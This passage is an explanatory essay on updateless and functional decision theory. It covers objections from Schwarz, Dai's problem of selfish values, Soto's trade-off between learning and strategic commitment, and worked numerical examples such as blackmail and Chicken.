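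Academic philosophers, including Gauthier and Meacham, have reached similar rules from other starting points. Barnett's more recent Oxford master's thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, starts from causal decision theory, in which you draw a diagram of causes and effects, set the variable for your act, and work out what follows. Barnett's agent chooses a policy instead of an act. Predictors and simulations respond to how the agent is disposed to act, so a policy-based account can count their responses as results of the choice.

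Barnett's agent also refuses to update on certain observations. In the thesis, Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive but defends it as necessary for dealing with predictors, and as a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances. Barnett also assumes that only one of the possible acts, one state of the world and one outcome will be actual. Not updating is therefore compatible with the ordinary view that only one world exists.

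### Does it really pay?

If the other worlds don't exist, it is harder to say in what sense the agent does well, because the people who would have benefited aren't real. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises this objection with a blackmail case. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because a good predictor wouldn't bother to blackmail people who refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and nothing you do now can change that.

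The right choice depends on the numbers more than the example suggests. Suppose ruin would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer demands $1 only after predicting that you will pay. If the predictor is wrong with probability *e*, refusing costs 100,000*e* dollars on average, while paying costs 1 − *e*. An agent that judges policies in advance should therefore refuse only if *e* is below about 1 in 100,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, refusing costs an average of $1,000 and paying costs 99 cents, so the agent should pay. Schwarz did specify an extremely reliable blackmailer. But in the cases where you should refuse under the theory, almost nobody who refuses receives the demand.

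That doesn't help the rare person who does face blackmail. Schwarz distinguishes two ways to compare how people do. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better. If you also count how often different people get blackmailed, those who refuse may do better. He thinks the second method makes sense for an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime, but even an engineer would choose differently in a world where somebody punished FDT agents.

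In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have children. You know they would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You also think your father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them and being miserable. Say a childless life is worth 10 to you, a miserable one 3 and non-existence 0. If everyone in the family follows the rule "have children", each gets 3. If they all follow the opposite rule, the first member gets 10 and the others never exist. A defender can say that the first rule is better once the family is large enough. Schwarz can answer that you already exist and could have 10. As in counterfactual mugging, they disagree about whether you should still weigh an outcome that you know didn't happen.

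Schwarz also thinks that changing what agents want is a simpler way to make them cooperate and resist blackmail. If a prisoner cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, she can stay silent without any new decision theory. In his version, if the clone stays silent, the two serve two years in total if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve ten years in total whatever she does. Similarly, someone with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Changing what agents want handles many of the cases people actually meet, but not all. A causal decision theorist who cares about the other branch still won't pay Omega, because caring about a person doesn't give you any causal influence over them.

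### Selfish values

People seem to have indexical values, which are values about "me", "here" or "now", and UDT can't easily represent them. Its utility function applies to complete histories of programs, and a complete history doesn't mark one of the people in it as "me". Dai puts this problem first in his list of open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

Suppose a machine will copy you tonight and put one person in room 1 and the other in room 2. Whoever wakes up in room 1 can take $10 or send $100 to room 2. Before going to sleep, you would want that person to send the $100. But if you wake up in room 1 and care only about yourself, you will take the $10, so your values aren't consistent over time. An agent using UDT sends the $100 because it never had selfish values of this kind. Dai wrote that UDT "solves" the problem only by assuming that it doesn't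 arise.

This is also why the reality of other worlds can't settle whether to pay Omega. The person in the other branch may be as real as you, but a selfish person will treat them as a stranger. Dai once considered a compromise in which how much you care about other people never changes, but how much you care about yourself shifts as you learn where you are. He tested it on a counterfactual mugging with a prize of $101 and a cost of $100. A completely updateless agent pays, because it gains 50 cents on average. Someone who cares even 1% less about the person in the other world refuses, because 99% of $101 is $99.99, which is less than the $100 cost.

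In a 2011 discussion of selfishness, one reader suggested that a selfish agent could care about a particular individual, including versions of that individual who might have existed. UDT can represent that preference because the preference doesn't depend on who is choosing. Dai replied that he instead wanted to explain the ordinary human tendency to care more about oneself than about others. After the copying, two people with that tendency would each favor a different person. Kosoy answers that rational copies would settle the disagreement by negotiating. That may be good advice for people with selfish values, but it doesn't show that they had no such values to begin with.

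### Which standpoint?

If an agent shouldn't judge policies by what it knows now, it has to judge them from some earlier state of knowledge. The all-universes hypothesis seems to supply one, since an agent could consider every universe before it has observed anything. But the earlier arguments over measure showed that the hypothesis doesn't determine how much weight each universe should get. It also doesn't help with mathematics, because an agent that already knows all of mathematics has no mathematical facts left to be updateless about.

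The choice can do damage. Soto (2024) describes a trade-off between learning and what he calls strategicness, the ability to coordinate with versions of yourself who might have learned something else. Learning a digit of pi may help you with many practical problems, but if you act on it, you can no longer cooperate with the version of you who would have found a different digit. The same is true of every other fact, and you can't know in advance which ones you would be better off ignoring.

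His main example is the game of Chicken, in which two players can each be aggressive or give way. Suppose that if only one is aggressive, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0, and that if both are aggressive, each loses 10. If you wait to see what the other player does, they can be aggressive and count on you to give way. You might therefore commit to aggression before you learn anything about them. If you think there is a 90% chance that they will give way, committing is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10, or 1.7. But if they reason the same way from the same estimate, you both commit and each lose 10. Even thinking about the other player is risky, because you might work out that they have already committed and then give way.

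Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of an agent that is afraid to learn. An updateless agent can always learn a fact and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so information shouldn't harm it. Soto agreed and said he had exaggerated to illustrate his point. But the agent still has to decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on, using early estimates that may be bad. Agents that start from different estimates may choose policies that clash. An agent that uses its later knowledge to correct the choice is updating.

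Another commenter proposed a simple rule: update on calculations but not on observations. Someone who followed it would pay Omega when the outcome depended on a coin, ordinary or quantum, but not when it depended on a digit of pi they had worked out. Thinking more clearly would then never leave them worse off by their own standards. Soto doubted that calculations and observations can be sharply separated, and thought that agents without the rule might exploit those who followed it. The commenter was willing to accept some losses in such cases, having found the consequences of ignoring mathematics much worse. That seems a sensible position for a person deciding how to live.

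Nesov defended a more ambitious view in a comment on Stastny's post. In a case with three agents, the first knows that the hundredth digit of pi is odd, the second thinks it is even, and the third doesn't know. The second agent can't exist as described, so the first has no direct reason to cooperate with it. But the third has to take both possibilities seriously, and the first can cooperate with the third. The second agent then matters to the first indirectly, because the third hasn't ruled it out. Nesov would replace a single policy for everyone with many smaller agreements of this kind. His proposal makes concern for impossible worlds less mysterious, though the first agent still needs a reason to bargain with the third.

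Soto and the AI researcher Abram Demski tried to build a theory of agents that learn mathematics gradually, but found that it left open exactly what the agents should update on. Some of their colleagues favour "open-minded" updatelessness, in which an agent can revise its starting point when it thinks of new possibilities. Soto thinks this helps identify safer commitments but doesn't remove the trade-off. Later posts on UDT listed on the wiki page include Cole Wyeth's *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (July 2025) and Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) and *Coherent Care* (February 2026).
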